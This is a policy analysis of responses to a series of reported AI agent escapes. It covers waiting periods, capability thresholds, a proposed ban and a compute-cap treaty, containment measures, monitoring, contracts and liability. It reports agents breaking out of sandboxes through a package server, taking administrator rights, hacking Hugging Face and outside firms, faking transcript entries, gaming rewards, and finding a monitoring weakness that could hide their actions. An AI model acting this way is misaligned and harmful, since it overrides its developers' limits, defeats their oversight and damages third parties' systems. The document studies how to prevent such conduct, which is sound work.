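METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If so, a developer that gave up AI altogether during the wait would work at roughly half speed, making *r* about one half. With a 90-day wait, generations that normally take 90 days would then come 135 days apart, reducing the pace to 67% of normal, compared with 50% in the simple calculation. A 60-day wait would reduce it to 75%. These figures probably still overstate the slowdown, because the developer would have its previous model to help during the wait.

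The control-rod argument is weaker in the fast case. Suppose the newest model cut the work on each generation from 90 days to 30, and research without it still takes 90. The developer then finishes the successor on day 90, just as the wait ends, so generations are 90 days apart rather than the 120 given by the simple calculation. If older models are nearly as useful, the developer could finish even sooner and never need the restricted model. A law could prevent this by forbidding all research on more capable models during the wait, but that would amount to a recurring pause and restrict far more.

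The proposed wait covers only a significantly more capable model, so a developer might make many small improvements without triggering it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, a qualified agency could also extend the wait beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. An agency that extended it until satisfied with a model's safety would turn a fixed delay into something close to a capability-threshold stop.

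### Stopping at a capability threshold

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November relies on thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises two principles set out by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company. The first would limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, on the ground that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and people's own capabilities grow. The second would require proof of safeguards at each threshold.

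The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have become more capable. It is a sensible place to start, given that in July agents experimented with faking entries in their own transcripts.

To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. It also reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare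 between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

That second weakness matters a good deal for agents. The persistence and teamwork of the July agents don't necessarily show up in how well a model predicts text, so a perplexity threshold alone could miss those traits.

Some AI companies have already promised to stop development at a threshold. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would do so if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cited all three commitments in early September and said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI's pause later that month was at least one such step, though the company decided for itself when to stop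 and what would count as a reason to resume.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September combines a permanent ban with a pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased that day, so the main source for the bill's contents is the sponsors' summary.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The ban would apply to any person or entity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face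 the "corporate death penalty".

Under the first definition, a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond that. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in his comment on the employees' letter that frontier companies are very close to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. If he is right, the ban would soon cover ordinary frontier models, and some lawyers might argue that it already does. The sponsors could narrow the ban by limiting it to systems that exceed human performance by a wide margin.

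The pause would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would therefore end when the agency is ready, regardless of what researchers have learned about safety by then. The pause could be short if the agency is set up quickly, but a dispute over funding or appointments could prolong it for reasons unrelated to AI. The summary doesn't define "advanced" development, so it is unclear how many companies the pause would bind.

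After the pause, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The cyberattack example closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face. But Congress could require this supervision without banning superintelligence, and the sponsors base their case for the ban on their belief that companies are losing control of the technology in general.

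### A treaty that caps compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal and also the strictest. It contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already combined a moratorium on dangerous AI development with principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

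The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is about a thousandth of the compute used to train a current frontier model. Even DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times that limit to train. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the draft would allow for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

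A second limit would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold makes sense given the training limits. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 running at half that rate would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so someone with an unregistered cluster could carry out training that would require approval.

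The draft also restricts research, which no other proposal here does to the same extent. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take less than 10^24 in a little over six years, and the cap would no longer prevent it. A single breakthrough could shorten that time considerably. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, alone provided about two years' worth of such progress.

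The treaty would require each member state to ban the restricted work within its borders. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that could admit other members. The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, propose to build up to the full treaty in stages, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. They also accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead.

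The draft may already be partly out of date. It aims to stop development before AI can automate much of AI research, because controlling how people use existing models would be more intrusive than controlling training, but according to Amodei that kind of automation is now under way. Under a cap on new training, companies could still use their existing models to look for better algorithms, so the cap would depend heavily on the research restrictions. A revised treaty might also need limits on internal use, such as waiting periods, though these are a mild limit.

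### International agreements and national rules

Of these proposals, only the two draft treaties would bind states to specific limits. Amodei's third step has an international aim but no terms yet, and the employees asked for an international effort without proposing what it should produce. Amodei's waiting period and fifth principle would be US law. The Sanders-Casar bill would also be national, but it would instruct the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. OpenAI wants companies to agree on common standards and, as Diario TI observes, assigns governments no specific role. Its proposal also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

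British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the principles he has announced include human control, transparency and independent verification. They do not include a limit on the speed of AI development, so the compact would pace development only if negotiators added one.

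A national rule can slow the country that adopts it without slowing its rivals. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. If a 90-day wait halved the American pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the United States would lose six months of its lead every year and have none left in one to two years. If research continued at half speed during the wait, the lead would last about a year and a half to three years. The actual loss could be smaller, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from.

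According to InfoCom, Amodei would instead hold China back by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and acting against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Scher and colleagues doubt that slowing down without global participation can gain enough time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause, and that a pact between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

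States could later copy a national waiting period into an agreement, but they would have to agree on several points that a single regulator could decide alone. They would need a shared test of when a model is significantly more capable than its predecessor, and a common starting point for the wait. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a less scrupulous developer could delay the start by declaring that training was still going on. States would also have to agree on which safety research is exempt and who may extend the wait. The rule would have to cover open-weight models, because a company in a country outside the agreement could use a published model to develop a successor from the day of its release, while the original developer was still waiting.

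## Technical measures aimed at the causes of escapes

OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt parts of their training and testing systems after the July breach, and stopped some of their work while they did so. Most of the measures come from ordinary computer security, but here the likely attacker is the company's own model, which is already inside its systems and running in hundreds or thousands of copies.

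### Network isolation and limits on credentials

Network isolation closes the paths from a sandbox to the internet. The July agents got out through a package server, so OpenAI now treats shared services as possible escape routes. It requires risky workloads to run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster.

The second set is worth having because agents make so many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. In July, one agent's discovery soon became available to the others. A second barrier of equal strength would cut each agent's chance of getting through both to one in a million, and the chance that any agent does so to about 0.1%. This holds only if beating one barrier doesn't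 help with the other. In July it did help, because the package server also gave agents a way round OpenAI's outbound network controls.

Isolation makes agents less useful. A programming agent needs software packages and a research agent needs web pages, so OpenAI had left access to both open. OpenAI can replace some of the live web with a stored copy, and it now allows live access for other research work only case by case.

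Limits on credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open a system) restrict how far an agent can get after its first success. In June, agents used their shared login to the package server to obtain administrator rights. OpenAI removed that login from new research workloads in early July and later cut back accounts with permanent broad access. Such limits add administrative work, and staff have to request access they used to have. A developer also can't cancel credentials that belong to someone else. Only Hugging Face and its users could cancel the ones that the July agents found in public.

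### Monitoring with the power to stop a run

Monitoring addresses late discovery. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the run, whereas on 27 June staff let the run continue.

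OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run it. False alarms also interrupt users' work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users of Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work.

Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. The company had to modify it for use in training so that the model would not learn to evade it. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

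### Checks before a run, and safeguards that stay on

Anthropic's three July cases took place in an outside tester's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. The company now requires outside testers to commit to a set of practices before they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, have the model itself look for weaknesses under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved.

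These checks take time, and the last one may also make a test less informative. A task that no model has solved may be impossible or just very hard, and very hard tasks reveal the most about a stronger model. Discarding all 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved would probably have removed some very hard tasks along with the impossible ones.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions. Its models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if someone has left the connection open.

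Staged removal of safeguards means starting with a small run, switching off only the safeguards that would distort the measurement, and keeping the others on until the results justify going further. OpenAI removed several safeguards at once for its July test, including a model that reviews risky actions. It later ran that model over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Working in stages requires extra runs, and leaving on a reviewer that blocks actions can make the tested model look less skilled than it is.

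### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. After the breach, OpenAI moved the weights of the July research models to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began changing the encryption keys. It had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July, so even keeping count of the copies is hard. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

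Restricting access to model weights slows researchers who need them for experiments. Neither company has reported stolen weights in the incidents described here, so this measure guards against a worse outcome than those incidents.

### Training models to stay within their authorised scope

The other measures limit what a misbehaving model can reach, while training is meant to reduce the misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so the model learns to cheat if cheating earns a good score.

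To test how far the effects of rewarding cheating spread, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and UK cases, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment identifies a possible cause but does not prove that it led to any real incident. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

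The obvious response is to repair the training tasks. In April Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The work also sets training back. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

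OpenAI gave Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test with a known incident in mind. The next version did worse at staying within its limits. Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

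*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The criticism applies well to standing instructions and monitors. It applies less well to removing rewards for cheating, because that changes what the model learns, although nobody can yet show how much misalignment remains afterwards.

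### The pauses and what the companies repaired

| What stopped | Main repairs | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Isolation of research systems, wider monitoring | By 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements for the training environment | 28 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, in September | The gap in the network filter, further software flaws, monitoring and shutdown systems | 1 October |
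| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Required practices for testers | By 31 August |
| Anthropic: internal cyber evaluations, briefly | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation | By 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | A monitor adapted to training, manual review | Mostly by 31 August, with some environments still paused |

OpenAI had already paused one model before it disclosed its part in the July breach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model, an internal one trained for long tasks, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

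The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them leave sandboxes and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. By December the pause had been over for two months, but OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped in September.

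Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. The effort began in April, before the summer's incidents, though it is sometimes cited as a response to them. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outsiders, where the July cases occurred. In August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

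OpenAI speaks of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. This estimate excludes the cost of the delayed research, which was probably far higher.

### Which measures would have helped

The grid below shows seven measures and five incidents. Each entry is a judgement about what would probably have happened in that incident if the measure had been in place and working, with everything else unchanged. "Shortened" also covers incidents that would have involved fewer agents or caused less damage.

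| Measure | OpenAI's package server, June | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's three organisations | UK institute's tests | OpenAI training run, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Not affected | Prevented |
| Limits on credentials | Prevented | Shortened | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Shortened | Prevented | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened |
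| Checks before the run | Shortened | Shortened | Prevented | Not affected | Not affected |
| Staged removal of safeguards | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened | Shortened | Not affected |
| Protection of weights | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Training to stay in scope | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened | Prevented | Not affected |

Isolation does best, and the one case it would not have prevented is the one where testers had deliberately given the models internet access. The UK institute objected to what the models did with that access. According to OpenAI, the actions counted as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and were not required for the task. A model that kept to its scope could therefore have avoided them without giving up the task.

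Credential limits would have closed the June route to administrator rights, which began with the shared login. OpenAI had already withdrawn that login from new workloads when the agents got out in July, but tighter credential limits at Hugging Face could have slowed their spread. The models in Anthropic's cases needed no credentials to get online.

The monitoring entry for Hugging Face is based on OpenAI's unverified claim that its current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. If the claim is correct, even a slow response would have been quick enough to prevent the breach. In Anthropic's cases, a monitor might have missed the first intrusion because the models may have believed the target was simulated, but it would probably have revealed the problem before July.

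Removing impossible tasks would have left far fewer agents looking for a way out of OpenAI's sandbox. This measure is rated only "shortened" because one agent is enough to find a hole and tell the rest. Staged removal is rated higher on the same incidents because OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach, although a real test would still have run without the classifiers.

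The September column gives the least support for relying on a single measure. OpenAI had attacked its own research systems in August to find weaknesses, but the gap remained. The agent also engaged in the behaviour even though the reward signal already penalised it.

### The escapes that followed OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's first repairs blocked the package server's known weak points and restricted the requests agents could send it, but agents soon escaped again through a different flaw. This clearly counts against the claim that repair works. Later in July OpenAI removed the server from the research environment, so the agent that escaped in September had to find another route.

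The second escape supports the view that repairs limit what can go wrong. In July, hundreds of agents attacked another company. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September one agent obtained a slow text connection to a public chatbot, checked that it worked and sent 18 more questions. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September escape.

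The comparison is imperfect because the September agent was working on a search task and had less reason to break into anything. The response also exposed a new fault. The run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch. The delay was harmless for a chatbot query, but the same delay in July would have given the agents time to spread further through Hugging Face's systems.

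The record supports a modest version of the claim. Removing a risky component and adding independent barriers seem to have reduced the harm, while patching individual holes did not contain agents for even two days. This evidence does not settle how long the improvement will last as models become more capable.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI companies, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

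OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would in effect require a safety case before training continues past each capability threshold. The company already has something similar internally. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, and *AI policy window* commits OpenAI to slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

OpenAI's safety case for the training run in the September incident assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second seems to have held, since an alert reached a reviewer, but detecting an escape is of limited use if the run continues. A fuller case would also have claimed that an alert stops the run within a stated time, and supported that claim with a drill on the real system.

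Once an assumption fails, the argument for continuing fails too, and the developer has to stop until it can repair the argument. OpenAI did roughly that in September. This has an advantage over a fixed delay because everyone knows what the stop is for. But a developer can build a persuasive argument on an assumption nobody has thought to question, and a company that judges its own argument has a strong incentive to find it convincing. An outside reviewer would help more with the conflict of interest than with the unquestioned assumption. How much this approach slows development depends on the standard of proof. OpenAI took 11 days to satisfy itself, but a regulator that wanted evidence against flaws nobody had yet found could take much longer.

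## Contracts, liability and insurance

The developers voluntarily made most of the repairs described so far. A contract can make the same precautions binding on two companies within days and without a new law. Liability applies later, making a company pay for harm it has caused, and insurance affects whether there is enough money to pay.

### Four contractual relationships

The contract between a developer and the firm that tests its models is the most directly relevant to the escapes. It should state whether the test environment has internet access, who checks this before a run starts, who may stop the run and how soon each side must report an incident. It should also give the developer access to the logs and include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Precise wording matters, since Anthropic blamed its July cases on "a misunderstanding between our evaluation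 partner and us" about internet access, as quoted by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. The nearest published example of better terms is the practices Anthropic now requires of outside testers, though a full contract would also need to settle who pays.

A cloud provider can cut off an agent without the developer's cooperation. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend a customer whose use endangers the service or anyone else. It would be useful to add a duty to preserve logs and an emergency contact on each side. But suspension also stops the customer's legitimate work, and a provider may hesitate to do that to one of its largest customers. A provider can also suspend only its own customers. In July the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, so a duty in OpenAI's cloud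 contracts would not have covered it.

With a business customer, the agent usually works inside the customer's systems, so the most useful contract terms limit what it can access. In April 2026, a coding agent used an access token with too many permissions to delete PocketOS's production databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A contractual right to stop the agent would not have helped, because the deletion happened too fast. Standard terms tend to protect the developer instead. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, generally capped each side's liability at a year's fees. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* advises customers to ask who tests the model they are buying, how those tests are isolated and how the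 contracts divide liability.

Governments have more bargaining power than most customers. A long-standing clause in US defence contracts requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery, preserve evidence and give investigators access. The clause protects defence information and the systems that hold it, so it might not apply if an agent left a developer's network and broke into an unrelated company. A government could extend the clause to any outside system that the developer's agents enter. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, describes a US executive order that only calls on companies to provide early access, but a government could make testing before release a condition of purchase. Neither condition would bind a developer that doesn't want government business.

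### An evaluation contract applied to the Meta and Google cases

The terms of Meta's and Google's contracts with Irregular are private, but we can work out what a well-drafted contract would have done. In both cases Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service and reportedly altered the victim's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*. Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, guessing passwords in one run and using exposed credentials in two others, according to ANI's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

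| Clause | Meta case | Google case |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular keeps the environment offline unless both sides agree otherwise in writing | Irregular in breach | Irregular in breach |
| Both sides confirm isolation and check target names before each run | Both in breach if neither checked | Both in breach if neither checked |
| Irregular watches for contact with outside systems and stops the run | Depends on how the run ended | Irregular probably in breach; Google says the model stopped by itself |
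| Irregular reports an intrusion within 72 hours of when it discovered it or should have | Depends on the date of the intrusion | Irregular probably in breach, having told Google in late July |
| The developer may inspect all logs | No breach, but Meta could have looked | No breach, but Google could have found the May intrusions |
| The party at fault covers the other's costs and any payments to outsiders | Meta could claim against Irregular | Google could claim against Irregular |
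| The developer may suspend testing until the fault is fixed | Meta could have stopped further tests | Google could have stopped further tests, once it knew |

Irregular would have some defences. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. In the scenario it describes, Irregular had checked the fictional company name but missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses, but in a handful of runs the models targeted the real domain. Irregular could therefore argue that the developer should bear part of the loss because its model left the intended target. A contract that required both sides to sign the pre-start check would support that division and give the developer a reason to examine the test setup.

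The deadline for reporting an intrusion depends heavily on when the reporting period starts. If it starts only when the contractor discovers the intrusion, Irregular could have told Google about the May intrusions in late July without breaking the contract. Adding "or should have discovered" would close that gap, but could lead to disputes about how closely anyone can watch thousands of long runs full of deliberate attacks. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and check for name clashes before every run. Meanwhile, it has cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

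Contracts between private companies do little to inform the public. In August, a reporter for The Record asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected, and the company declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public about six weeks later, although Irregular says it had notified all relevant developers in July. Google had told the three companies and federal authorities but thought the matter did not warrant public disclosure because its model had done no damage.

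An indemnity is also limited by what the company providing it can pay. Irregular raised $80 million last year and has said it earns millions in annual revenue. That would probably cover the cost of investigating a breach like Google's, but not the cost of a long shutdown at a bank or hospital.

### What the breached organisation can claim

The companies that the models broke into had signed none of these contracts, so they could not invoke the notice deadline or the indemnity, and they had not agreed to any cap on their claims. A contract can give an outsider rights if the parties intend it to, so a developer and a tester could promise to compensate anyone whose systems a test enters. Without such a promise, the victim has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between parties with no contract.

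To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Hugging Face would have a fairly strong argument on reasonable care, because OpenAI's staff knew two weeks before the breach that agents had taken over a server, and they let the run continue. OpenAI could reply that nobody had foreseen an attack on another company through a previously unknown flaw. That reply is less convincing for Irregular's open connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted by Semafor, calls blocking internet access in tests a matter of "basic control measures".

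Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, and a tester working at that scale should expect an incident eventually. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs is about 63%.

The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle, because negligence law often denies compensation for financial losses, such as staff time, when nothing physical has been damaged. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to allow such claims when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He also proposes borrowing a malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help a victim that cannot see inside the developer's systems. A defendant could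 still argue that the victim was partly at fault. Irregular has already remarked that the real domain lacked several common security practices.

Strict liability makes a developer liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law applies it to activities that remain dangerous despite precautions, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. OpenAI would have to pay for the harm its agents caused at Hugging Face even if its sandbox had been the best available. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to consider whether a risky test is worth running at all, whereas under negligence it can run as many as it likes if it runs each one carefully.

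Courts would still have to decide that testing AI agents is abnormally dangerous. The misconfigured tests are weak evidence for that, because ordinary care would have prevented them. The September escape at OpenAI is better evidence, because it happened despite a costly effort at containment.

### Computer-misuse laws and the problem of intent

Breaking into a computer is also a crime in many countries, but lawmakers wrote those laws with human hackers in mind. The main US federal statute covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the British one requires that the person intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. A court cannot convict an agent, because it is not a legal person, and OpenAI's staff did not mean to break into Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests, people intended a break-in, but only into a simulated company. Because the agent carried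 out the act but only people's intentions count in law, prosecutors may find nobody who meets every element of the offence.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach will test how far the law can close this gap. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a California hacking law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST also cites a provision, in force since January, barring a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

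That provision removes one defence but does not prove knowledge. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI knew in June that agents had broken into its package server, but there is no evidence that it knew about Hugging Face before 20 July. The court may have to decide whether knowing that agents break through barriers amounts to knowingly causing them to enter a particular stranger's system. If it does, a company that resumes testing after one escape will face much greater legal risk from the next.

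The suit could also fail before reaching that question, with Hugging Face not involved in it. LASST says the breach forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Rather than damages for Hugging Face, it wants a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering outside systems without permission and require safer development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

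Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. After the September disclosures, he sought a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). If a judge granted that request, a single state court would impose something close to a capability-threshold stop without an international agreement or a new statute.

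### The Australian case and harm across borders

The incidents Uthmeier cites include the hack of an Australian government website that contained health information. He can use the hack as evidence of danger to Floridians but cannot recover Australia's losses.

Australia could sue in its own courts, which generally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The judges would first have to decide whether that was Australia, where the agency suffered the harm, or the United States, where OpenAI is based. If Australia won and OpenAI refused to pay, the government would probably have to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. American states usually recognise foreign awards of damages, but not foreign fines. Suing in California would avoid that step, but Australia would have to argue the case under another country's rules. A small foreign company in the same position might drop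 the claim.

Contracts can help a little. A government that buys AI services could require the developer to accept the jurisdiction of its courts for any claim, including claims by agencies that never used the product. An international agreement could do this for everyone by settling in advance which courts hear such cases and requiring other states to enforce the judgments, as the conventions on nuclear accidents do. Such an agreement would not slow AI development, and states might find it easier to accept than a limit on its pace.

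### When the loss exceeds the company's assets

Liability deters carelessness only if the company can pay. If *p* is the chance of an accident in a year, *L* the loss it would cause and *A* the company's assets, the most the company can expect to pay is

*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where min(*L*, *A*) means the smaller of the two amounts. Once the loss exceeds the assets, making it larger costs the company nothing more.

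Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut its annual probability from 1% to 0.1%.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, counting the full loss | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| A company with $2 billion in assets | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |
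| A company with $100 million in assets | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
| An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

The safeguard is worthwhile for society and for the larger company. The smaller one would spend $5 million to save $0.9 million, so liability alone gives it no financial reason to adopt it. In this example, the same is true of any company with less than about $556 million in assets. The largest developers have far more than that, but a testing contractor or a start-up adapting an open-weight model may have less, and a big enough catastrophe would exceed anyone's assets.

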